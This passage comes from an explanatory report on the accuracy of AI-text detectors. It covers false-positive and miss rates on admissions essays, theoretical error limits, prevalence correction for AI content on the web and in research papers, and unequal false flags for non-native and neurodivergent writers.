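| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 53.7% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 23.2% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 34.5% |

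The first three columns show false-positive rates, and the last includes both correct and false flags. On GPTZero's strictest reading, 56% of the 2025 applicants had at least one flagged essay.

Pangram's rate, with "mixed" verdicts included, doubled from 1.4% in 2020 to 2.8% in 2022, a larger change than chance would normally produce in a sample of this size. Some of the 2022 flags may have been correct, since a few applicants may have tried ChatGPT on the last day and others may have used writing tools based on earlier language models. Or the 2022 applicants may have written differently from those in 2020. Either way, one year's rate did not reliably predict another's, even at the same programme with the same software.

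Pangram's own tests found a much lower rate of false flags on human essays. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98 percent accuracy* reports that version 3.0 classified 99.84% of them as fully human, so 0.16% got a label involving AI. Version 3.1 applied an "AI" or "mixed" label to the admissions essays 9 to 18 times as often. The two versions' labels may not match exactly, but an admissions office that relied on the company's figure would have expected far fewer false flags than it got.

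Formatting also affects what a detector flags. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay prompts and formatting marks left over from file conversion. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. A university that uploaded the uncleaned text would have had many more essays flagged.

### AI text that detectors miss

No archive of AI text represents what students or authors will submit, so testers generate their own. The sensitivity they measure depends on the prompts they use.

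Epoch AI used three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to generate 297 passages from short, plain prompts. Pangram missed none of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. The same models also wrote 297 passages on matching topics, each in the style of a particular author whose work they had been shown. Many more of these got through:

| Detector | All imitations missed | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing |
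|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 11% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 18% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, missing 16 of 33. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Scientific prose may be harder to classify because its stock phrasing leaves less room for a writer's habits to show, but the test wasn't designed to find out why. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate to 6.1% and GPTZero's to 8.8%.

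If a detector misses 25% of AI-written scientific papers, a clean result lowers the odds that a paper is AI-written only to about a quarter of what they were before the test.

Error rates also depend on language. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the AI text in a set of non-English samples, and an open-source detector caught 36.3%.

Tools that rewrite AI text can lower sensitivity further, by very different amounts. In tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram missed 5% or less of the text rewritten by one such tool in every genre, while GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, depending on the genre. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that a newer version of Pangram missed nearly all the text rewritten by another tool. According to The Decoder, Pangram reports that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common rewriting tools. These figures can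 all be accurate because the tools, texts and detector versions differed. Sensitivity measured on unaltered AI text is best read as an upper limit for writers who are trying to avoid detection.

### Text that AI has edited

Testers disagree about how to label edited text. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a language model has rewritten or polished as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one of their collections change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The researchers didn't score Pangram on edited text, because many of its "errors" would have been differences of definition.

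According to eesel AI, Pangram reports that version 4 labels 0.01% of student texts edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini as fully AI-generated, compared with 0.18% for the previous generation. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports much higher flag rates for abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram 3.2 flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero 49%, although some of those originals may already have contained AI text.

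Much of the gap between 0.01% and 64% probably comes from what each test counts. Pangram's figure covers only "fully AI" verdicts, while the other study counts any score of at least 0.5. Abstracts also differ from student writing, and the detector versions differ. A student who ran an essay through a grammar tool would want to know how often Pangram returns any AI label, which the 0.01% figure doesn't measure.

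Pangram's training method helps explain why AI-edited text is hard to assess. The company had AI systems edit human texts to varying degrees and gave each result a label from 0 to 1, based on how much it differed from the original. Pangram then hired three experts, who generally agreed with this measure about which of two texts had been edited more. But a teacher has only the final essay, so the software must estimate how much it differs from a missing draft.

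*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that editing also leaves less regular traces than generation. Some words still indicate editing across many texts. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. Those ratios are less helpful for judging a single essay, which may contain neither word or may come from a student who often uses both.

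Detectors that report a percentage of AI-generated text can also misjudge essays that mix human and AI writing. Times Higher Education describes a test in which Turnitin's score was often too high for essays with 15% to 40% AI-generated words and consistently too low for those with 70% to 100%. The scores therefore understated the difference between lightly and heavily assisted essays.

### The lowest error any detector could reach

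Even an ideal detector would make some errors. A human produces text x with probability P_H(x), and an AI produces it with probability P_A(x). When half of all texts come from each source, the ideal detector picks the likelier source, and text x adds ½ × min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} to its average error. Summing over all texts gives Schnell's limit of ½ × (1 − TV).

Adding this up over all texts gives half the overlap between the two sources. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| over all texts. Each source's probabilities add up to 1, so the overlap equals 1 − TV, which gives the limit.

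Suppose there were only three possible essays. A human writes them with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and an AI with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The ideal detector attributes the first essay to the human and the third to the AI, and can only guess at the second. The overlap is 10% + 20% + 10% = 40%, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6 and the lowest average error is half the overlap, or 20%.

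The formula applies only at a base rate of 50%. If AI wrote 10% of the essays in this example, even the third essay would more often be human. Human copies of it would make up 9% of all essays and AI copies 7%. A detector that minimised its total errors would then flag nothing and be wrong 10% of the time.

A measured error rate also gives a lower bound on TV, the distance between the two sources, since no detector can beat the minimum error. Pangram 4's reported errors (0.0041% of human texts and 0.34% of AI texts) average about 0.17%. If they are right, TV was at least 0.996 for the texts in those tests. On Epoch AI's scientific imitations, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 25% of the AI ones, an average error of 12.5%, which implies a TV of at least about 0.75. The true figure could be higher, since a better detector might find differences that Pangram missed.

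Schnell sees no contradiction between the conclusions that two groups of researchers have drawn from this theory, because the groups address different questions. Sadasivan and colleagues consider what happens as AI text becomes more like human text. They argue that detection gets harder, and they show that paraphrasing can make it much harder. Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much text a detector needs while some difference remains, and they argue that detection is still possible with enough of it.

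An invented example shows both effects. Suppose that a turn of phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, independently from one sentence to the next. With a single sentence, TV is 0.2 and the lowest average error is 40%. The error falls to about 15% with 25 sentences and about 2% with 101. If the AI imitates people better and uses the phrase in only 44% of its sentences, the error with 101 sentences rises to about 34%. More text would lower it again, but the length of a student's essay is fixed.

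Real sentences aren't independent, so extra length helps less than in this example. Schnell also points out that a longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that its error will approach zero.

### Why published rates don't carry over

Human writing and AI writing also each come from many sources. A novelist and a schoolchild produce different texts, as do two AI models, or one model with two different prompts. Schnell therefore argues that a validation result applies to a detector tested on particular data, not to the detector alone.

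Pangram's own figures, reported in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), put its false-positive rate at the time at 0.004% for academic essays and 0.23% for recipes, more than fifty times as high. Emi also describes an early training failure in which the software learned to recognise the odd formatting of pronunciation guides in the human texts from one collection of Wikipedia articles. The software did very well on test articles from that collection but badly on articles that staff had gathered by hand.

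Miss rates vary just as much. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a miss rate of 0.14% for Pangram 3.3, from an evaluation on texts held back from training. Pangram later compared version 4 with its predecessor on about 520,000 samples from 26 AI models, and the predecessor missed 1.99%, according to eesel AI. If that predecessor was version 3.3, its miss rate was about 14 times as high in the second test.

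Public benchmarks become less useful over time because companies can train on them. Pangram's *Model card* warns against trusting a benchmark as a current measure once it is public. This is a reason to be cautious about a result of zero false flags on RAID texts, which have been public since 2024.

Criticism of detectors goes out of date as quickly as praise. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI text and flagged 9% of human text, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 3. OpenAI withdrew it that July, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?*. In 2024 the researchers behind RAID found that detectors fell short of their makers' claims, according to Axios' *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (2024). The same year, Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) put GPTZero's miss rate at 10% and Originality.ai's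 false-positive rate at 9.2%. Those figures came from a competitor, but the later independent tests suggest that both tools have improved a great deal since. By August 2026, Nature was presenting the progress as fact in the headline *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (2026).

An update can make a detector more accurate on most writing but less accurate on some kinds. With version 3.3, Pangram reported fewer false flags overall but slightly more on human text that had gone through Google Translate. Users also can't keep a version that has tested well. The Decoder reported that Pangram planned to offer version 3 only until 30 September 2026, so Epoch AI's results for Pangram and those from the admissions essays don't describe the version that replaced it. Jabarian and Imas expected their results to become outdated and called for routine public audits.

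A teacher can audit a detector by running it on old coursework. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes an audit of 278 reading responses that students wrote before ChatGPT's launch. Pangram labelled all of them human. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate on such work could still be as high as about 1.1%, or higher if the same students wrote several of the responses. That limit is hundreds of times higher than the rate Pangram claims, but it comes from the kind of assignment the teacher has to judge. The teacher would need to repeat the audit whenever Pangram changes its model.

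## Estimating how common AI content is

An audit of old coursework also helps a university estimate how many of its recent essays AI wrote. The university can't observe that base rate. It sees only the share of essays that its detector flags, which includes false flags and leaves out misses. Doctors face the same problem when they screen a population for a disease. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the adjustment now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

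### From the flagged share to the base rate

Let p be the flagged share, with b, s and f standing for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate as before. Correct flags and false flags add up to p:

p = b × s + (1 − b) × f

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = b × (s − f). Dividing by s − f gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

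The flagged share would be f if people had written every essay and s if AI had written them all. The correction estimates the base rate from where the observed share falls between f and s. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails when s and f are equal, because the detector then flags the same share of essays whatever the base rate is.

For a detector with a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the correction gives:

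| Flagged share | Estimated base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 12% | 11% | 67% |
| 14% | 14% | 72% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 91% |

At a flagged share of 5%, nearly all the flags are false and the raw figure is about seven times too high. At 14%, false flags and misses cancel out. At 30%, misses outnumber false flags, so the raw figure is too low. A flagged share below 4.5% would give a negative estimate of the base rate. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that such a result doesn't fit the assumed error rates, though it can also arise by chance in a small sample.

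An error in the false-positive rate, f, matters most when AI text is rare. If the true rate were 3.5%, a flagged share of 5% would imply a base rate of 2.2%, three times the figure in the table. The estimate for a flagged share of 30% would barely change. An error in the sensitivity, s, matters more when AI text is common. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 72.5%, a flagged share of 30% would imply a base rate of 46%.

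The correction also magnifies chance variation. If a detector flags 12% of 1,000 essays, the margin of error on the flagged share is about 2 percentage points either way. The correction divides by s − f, here 0.68, which widens the margin to about 3 points for the estimated base rate.

### Five million web pages

The error rates in that example come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an October 2026 study of how much of the web contains AI text. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

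The researchers ran two detectors. Open Pangram, a free model that Pangram released for research, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages with some English. They set the thresholds to flag 1% of the human-written texts in benchmark collections.

They then checked the false positive rate on web pages, using the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 as a negative control because they assume AI text was negligible then. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. If it flagged 5% of English pages in a new sample, the 1% benchmark rate would give an estimated base rate of 5.6%, while the measured 4.5% rate would give 0.7%. False positives on bilingual pages, which were about a quarter of the total, would alone have made roughly 7% of all pages look AI-generated before ChatGPT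 existed.

These flags seem to be errors rather than early AI text. Pangram's commercial version 4 checked 1,593 of the control pages that Open Pangram had flagged, and flagged none of them. The false flags also clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. "Bilingual" is a loose label because the language tag can pick up menus and footers as well as the main text.

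The researchers had no web pages known to be AI-generated, so they estimated sensitivity from benchmarks. They excluded texts from collections that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data, which lowered Open Pangram's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Keeping those texts would have made the estimated base rate about a fifth too low.

Error rates vary too much across the web for a single correction, so the researchers sorted pages into groups by language, length, domain ending (such as .com or .gov) and how central the site is in the web's network of links. They then fitted a Bayesian model to estimate the base rate in each group and the detectors' error rates. Such a model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it to those that best explain the data. The control snapshots mainly determine the false-positive rates,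 and the benchmarks help determine sensitivity. Because AI models and the web have both changed since 2021, the Bayesian model allows the error rates to shift once after the control period. Finally, the researchers weighted each group by its number of pages in the archive.

They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. Open Pangram's false-positive rate on English control pages was 5.2% for .com and 3.4% for .gov. With these base rates and a sensitivity of 72.5%, roughly 85% of its flags on .com pages would be correct, compared with 57% on .gov pages.

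The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. No recent pages are known to be human-written, so a rise in flags since 2021 could come from more AI text or more false flags. When the model let the error rates shift once, its estimates for August 2026 ranged from 22.3% to 24.2% across other settings. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers let the false-positive rate drift from snapshot to snapshot, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. They couldn't tell from the pilot data which version was right. A large rise in AI text since 2022 is therefore well supported, but the 24% figure depends on assuming a single shift.

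Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same open detector and archive but got a much lower number. Pew sampled 490,000 English-language pages and reported the flagged share without correcting it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives Pew's result as 10%, while its own estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%.

The lack of a correction explains little of this gap. Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT at Pew's threshold. With that false positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, correcting a flagged share of 10% gives a base rate of 12.6%. The choice of pages matters more. The larger study estimates that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of pages if the study had counted all English-language pages, including those with little text, and skipped its text extraction. Pew's 10% is below this range, although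 the researchers say the range brackets it. The different thresholds may account for the remaining difference.

Pew's figures also depend on which pages it counts. It found signs of AI in 35% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot that were dated after ChatGPT's release. The share of all pages is much lower because the web still holds a great deal of older writing.

### Why a total tolerates errors that a verdict doesn't

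Suppose the detector with a 4.5% false-positive rate and 72.5% sensitivity flags 1,200 of 10,000 pages. The corrected estimate is about 1,100 AI-generated pages: the 1,200 flagged, minus about 400 flagged wrongly, plus about 300 that the detector missed. The correction doesn't show which flags are wrong, so it doesn't help someone accused over a flagged page. Without other evidence, each flagged page still has a one-in-three chance of being human-written.

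Pew Research Center found the same contrast when it ran a commercial Pangram model on 62,370 of its pages. The two models disagreed on 4% of the pages, or roughly 2,500, but their overall percentages were reasonably close because many of the disagreements offset each other.

However, errors can be subtracted only if their size is known. For medical tests, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased error rates for the specific application.

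A university that has measured its detector's false-positive rate on old coursework can partly answer the objection that nobody knows the base rate in a real cohort. If the false-positive rate is 1% and the detector flags 10% of this year's essays, the base rate is about 10% if sensitivity is 90%, and about 18% if it is 50%.

### Estimating a share without classifying anything

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI content without classifying individual documents. In an invented example, the word "intricate" appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If 1.8% of the sentences in this year's papers contain it, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 20% AI sentences. This estimate can be useful even though the word is poor at identifying individual AI sentences. Using it to flag them would miss 95%, and 44% of the flagged sentences would be human.

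Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, apply this idea to the whole vocabulary. They first measured how often each word appears in sentences from papers written before ChatGPT. For comparison, they had a language model reduce real paragraphs to outlines and write new paragraphs from them, as a scientist might. If α is the share of AI-modified sentences in a new collection, the probability of drawing a sentence x from it is

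(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

where P(x) and Q(x) are its probabilities under the human and AI word frequencies. The researchers choose the α that makes all the observed sentences together most probable. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share of 0% to 25%, its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. It tended to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones.

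They applied the method to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. In computer science abstracts, the estimated share rose from 2.4% in November 2022, which is probably almost all error, to 22.5% by September 2024. It reached 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the Nature group of journals. These figures are shares of sentences, not papers, that AI substantially changed. Having AI proofread the abstracts raised the estimates by about one percentage point. Only 2 of 200 computer science papers from February 2024 disclosed any use of a language model, so relying on authors' disclosures would have given a much lower estimate.

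This method needs a negative control too. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied an earlier version of it to papers from arXiv, a server for research papers not yet reviewed by a journal. In October 2025, arXiv had restricted review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in AI-generated ones. On the control papers, from 2020 to 2022, the method estimated the AI share at 13.1% for review and position papers and 1.9% for other research, so part of any later difference between the two groups would be error.

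Elazar and Antoniak corrected each figure separately and got 2025 shares of 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for other papers. Reversing their correction gives uncorrected figures of about 38% and 20%, so the correction nearly halved the gap between the two groups. They assumed that the method missed no AI text. If it did miss some, both estimates are too low. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of their 2020–2022 papers and put the 2025 shares at 43.3% and 23.3%.

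### When the error rates are uncertain

Sensitivity is the hardest number to estimate, because new AI models appear faster than labelled collections of their output. Much of the AI text used to calibrate the web study came from 2023 models. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of the AI text in benchmarks, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. If most of Open Pangram's flags are right, Binoculars catches a much smaller share of AI text on today's web than it did in the benchmarks.

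The right sensitivity depends on how people use AI, because a detector may flag mixed text at a different rate from fully AI-generated text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of texts in a set written by people and AI together, compared with 72% of fully AI-generated text in an older benchmark. With a flagged share of 12% and the same 4.5% false-positive rate, using a sensitivity of 94% instead of 72% would lower the estimated base rate from 11% to 8.4%.

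Mixed text also changes what researchers are counting. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) looked for words that had suddenly become more common, and estimated that language models helped write at least 150,000 (10%) of the 1.5 million papers that PubMed adds each year. *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026), published in Nature in August, covered papers from the previous December. AI use has surely grown, but "signs of AI help" could include light editing, so the 90% is not an estimate of how many papers AI wrote.

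Errors that vary by language are even harder to correct. Open Pangram, the open-source detector, caught only about a third of non-English AI text, and more than half of the non-English pages in the web study were in languages that none of the test collections covered. The study's estimate for pages without English was 17.0%, but it ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across alternative models that allowed error rates to shift. For English-only pages, the range was just 32.2% to 33.6%. The 17.0% figure is an average over many languages and may not be right for any one of them.

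### What student surveys count

Students report far more AI use in surveys than detectors find in their writing. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that 88% of 1,041 British students had used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. The next survey, from December 2025, found 94%. By comparison, GPTZero's strictest reading flagged 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays. Reported use differs between institutions. At St. Olaf College in the United States, the *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of students had never used a generative AI tool that school year, and only 13% used one often or very often.

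These figures are consistent because most of the AI use that students report leaves no AI text in the essay. The most common uses in Freeman's survey were explaining concepts (58%), summarising articles (48%) and suggesting research ideas (41%), according to Pi Media's *88% of Students Now Use AI in Assessments, Universities Warned to Adapt*.

Self-reported AI use also differs from the base rate of rule-breaking. One course may encourage students to use AI for summaries while another forbids it, and a survey of AI use counts both alike. Even some of the 12% of British students who had put AI text directly into assessed work may have had permission. Students who broke the rules also have a reason not to say so, which would push the survey figure below the true one. To estimate the base rate of misconduct, a university would have to survey students anonymously about what they did on a specific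 assignment and compare their answers with that assignment's rules.

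## False positives that fall unevenly on groups of writers

A false-positive rate is an average over everyone whose writing went into the test. Suppose a university uses a detector that flags 0.5% of the human-written essays from nine-tenths of its students and 5.5% of those from the other tenth. The overall rate is 1%, but honest students in the smaller group are eleven times as likely to be falsely flagged as those in the larger group. An audit that pools everyone's old coursework would miss this difference.

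### The 2023 experiment on TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). In March 2023, the researchers ran seven popular detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 91 essays from a Chinese education website. People wrote these essays in or before 2020 for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, so every flag was a false positive. For comparison, the researchers used 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old).

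On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

The researchers then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged as AI-generated fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now edited the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays to sound like a non-native speaker's, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

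Language background may not explain the whole gap between 61% and 5%. Neither sample was large, and the two groups also differed in age and writing task. The rewriting tests avoid these differences by comparing each essay with another version of itself. In those tests, changing the vocabulary was enough to reverse many of the verdicts.

### Why predictable writing gets flagged

The researchers traced much of the gap to perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model. The model goes through the text one word at a time. Before each word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities of the words that actually came next:

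perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | the words before it))

Suppose a language model assigns the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If the writer replaces one of the 1/8 words with a rare synonym that has a probability of 1/2,048, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16.

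Language models mostly pick high-probability words, so AI text tends to have low perplexity. A simple detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. But people write predictable prose too, and someone writing in a second language may rely on a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions. In the 2023 experiment, the 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, and using ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary raised their perplexity. Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 machine-learning conference papers from just before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores.

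Grammatical mistakes raise perplexity, because language models assign them low probability. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' essays had higher perplexity, probably because the learners got many of Czech's complicated word forms wrong.

Correcting mistakes can make a text look more AI-generated to a detector. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, made minimal grammar corrections to essays by non-native writers. The essays' AI scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the rise for writing by fluent native speakers. With a detector of this kind, a student could raise her risk of a false flag by fixing her grammar and lower it by choosing rarer words.

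### Newer tests

A detector can use perplexity without penalising second-language writers. In a 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues at ETS built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test that ETS runs. The detectors combined perplexity with other language features and were nearly 100% accurate. According to Schnell, the team found no evidence that the detectors put non-native writers at a disadvantage. Schnell sees no contradiction with the 2023 results, because the ETS team developed and tested its detectors on a single standardised exam, while the 2023 experiment tested existing general-purpose detectors. The ETS result therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose detector would be fair to students writing coursework.

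Al Ali and colleagues reran the 2023 essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, whereas the best of the 2023 detectors had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. The newer rate is still far too high for classroom use, because even if the detector caught 90% of AI text, a flag on a TOEFL essay would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap, but the researchers didn't identify what. In Czech, Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native speakers', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

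The admissions essays are more encouraging. Isley and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a control and found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English-language test. A gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. GPTZero's strictest reading produced only about 30 false flags over the three control years, too few to rule out that one group's rate was twice the other's. But even twice a rate of 0.1% to 0.3% is under 1%. These applicants may also write better English than many undergraduates who are still learning it.

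*Style as a Confound* examined 104,752 manuscripts by non-native speakers from before 2023, together with versions that professional editors had corrected by hand. Here are the shares flagged by some of its 13 detectors, none of them a commercial product:

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
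| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The highest rates mostly reflect how the researchers set the threshold. They rescaled every detector's scores from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. The log-rank detector gave human manuscripts an average score of 0.98, so it flagged everything. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reports that GLTR, another detector based on word predictability, flagged 99.3% of a benchmark's human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95.

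*Style as a Confound* also includes no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between groups. Its before-and-after comparison is more informative, showing that the same human editing cut MAGE's false flags by more than half and raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter. An author who pays for editing can't tell whether it will raise or lower her score unless she knows which detector the journal uses.

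### Detectors that still show a gap

Detectors that treat predictability itself as evidence of AI are the most prone to this bias. Smirnov measured it by comparing formal and informal human writing. A log-rank detector, which looks at how high each word ranks among a language model's guesses, gave the formal text the more AI-like score in 91% of pairs, and GLTR did so in 87%. An unbiased detector would do so in 50%. Fast-DetectGPT did so in 33% and Binoculars in 45%, so neither was biased against formal writing.

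These false positives occur because detectors that use raw predictability consider how likely an AI is to produce the words but ignore how likely a person is to produce them. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how strongly the words suggest AI. A phrase such as "on the other hand" is predictable, but people use it often, so it is poor evidence of AI. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly correct for this problem by comparing the text's predictability with what would be normal in that context.

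Openly available classifiers trained on human and AI samples also show a gap. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four open detectors on about 8,000 American school essays, half of them by English learners. From their discussion, "recall" seems to mean the share of human essays that a detector correctly labels as human. If so, the detector Desklib recognized 77% of the learners' essays and 85% of the others as human, and the other three detectors also did worse on learners, by 2 to 6 percentage points. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled learners' essays as AI more often. It also suggests that some of these gaps may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes. That could apply to the TOEFL essays, whose writers had to follow a strict exam format.

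Smirnov makes the stronger claim that no general-purpose detector can avoid the problem. Predictability is the only signal that still works on AI models a detector hasn't seen in training, but it also gets formal writers flagged. None of the retraining methods, thresholds or combinations of detectors that Smirnov tried removed the bias without weakening detection. When set to catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar AI models, one detector flagged 69% of the formal human writing from unfamiliar collections, compared with 13% from familiar ones. Companies that keep retraining on new AI models and many kinds of human writing face the milder version of this trade-off, which may be why GPTZero did so well on the admissions essays.

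*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that watermark checks don't have this bias, because their statistical test doesn't depend on how the human text reads.

### Autistic and other neurodivergent writers

The claim that detectors flag autistic people more often rests mainly on anecdotes. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) mentions a professor accused of using AI because of their emails, and a student accused by her own professor. Both thought their autistic style of writing was the reason. Two other researchers ran samples of their own writing through several detectors, got many false flags and suspected their neurodivergence played a part.

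Chambers and Kelley tried to measure the effect with about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut all the posts to 300 words so that length couldn't affect the result, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence about autism. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forums people posted in, and the two sets of forums discuss different subjects. They argue that misclassifying some writers probably made the measured gap smaller than the real one. That may be true, but the difference in subject matter could also have created the gap. Perplexity was no lower in the autism forums, so the explanation for false positives among second-language writers doesn't seem to apply. The study also used OpenAI's 2019 detector, which was built to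 recognise a language model released long before ChatGPT.

Basu and colleagues compared essays by students with and without disabilities. Disability is a much broader category than neurodivergence. Three of their detectors did worse on the disabled students' essays, and one did better.

None of these tests used a current commercial detector. Turnitin has checked for bias against English learners and, according to Chambers and Kelley, found a significant difference only in texts below its 300-word minimum. It can't easily do the same for neurodivergent students because, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it has no medical histories to identify them by.

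### Equal error rates, unequal predictive values

Even if a detector has the same error rates for every group, its flags will be more reliable for groups that use AI more. In the 2025 admissions data, 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones had at least one flagged essay. Almost nobody in either group had one before ChatGPT, so most of this difference probably reflects real AI use.

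Take two groups of 1,000 essays with base rates of 40% and 70%, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate for both:

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 360 of 400 | 630 of 700 |
| False flags | 30 of 600 | 15 of 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92.3% | 97.7% |

An honest writer has the same 5% risk of being wrongly flagged in both groups. But 7.7% of the flags are wrong in the group that uses AI less, compared with 2.3% in the other.

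A university might want flags to be equally reliable for both groups. The odds rule shows what that would take. Writing π for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value and FPR for the false-positive rate, the rule is

PPV/(1 − PPV) = (sensitivity/FPR) × π/(1 − π)

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

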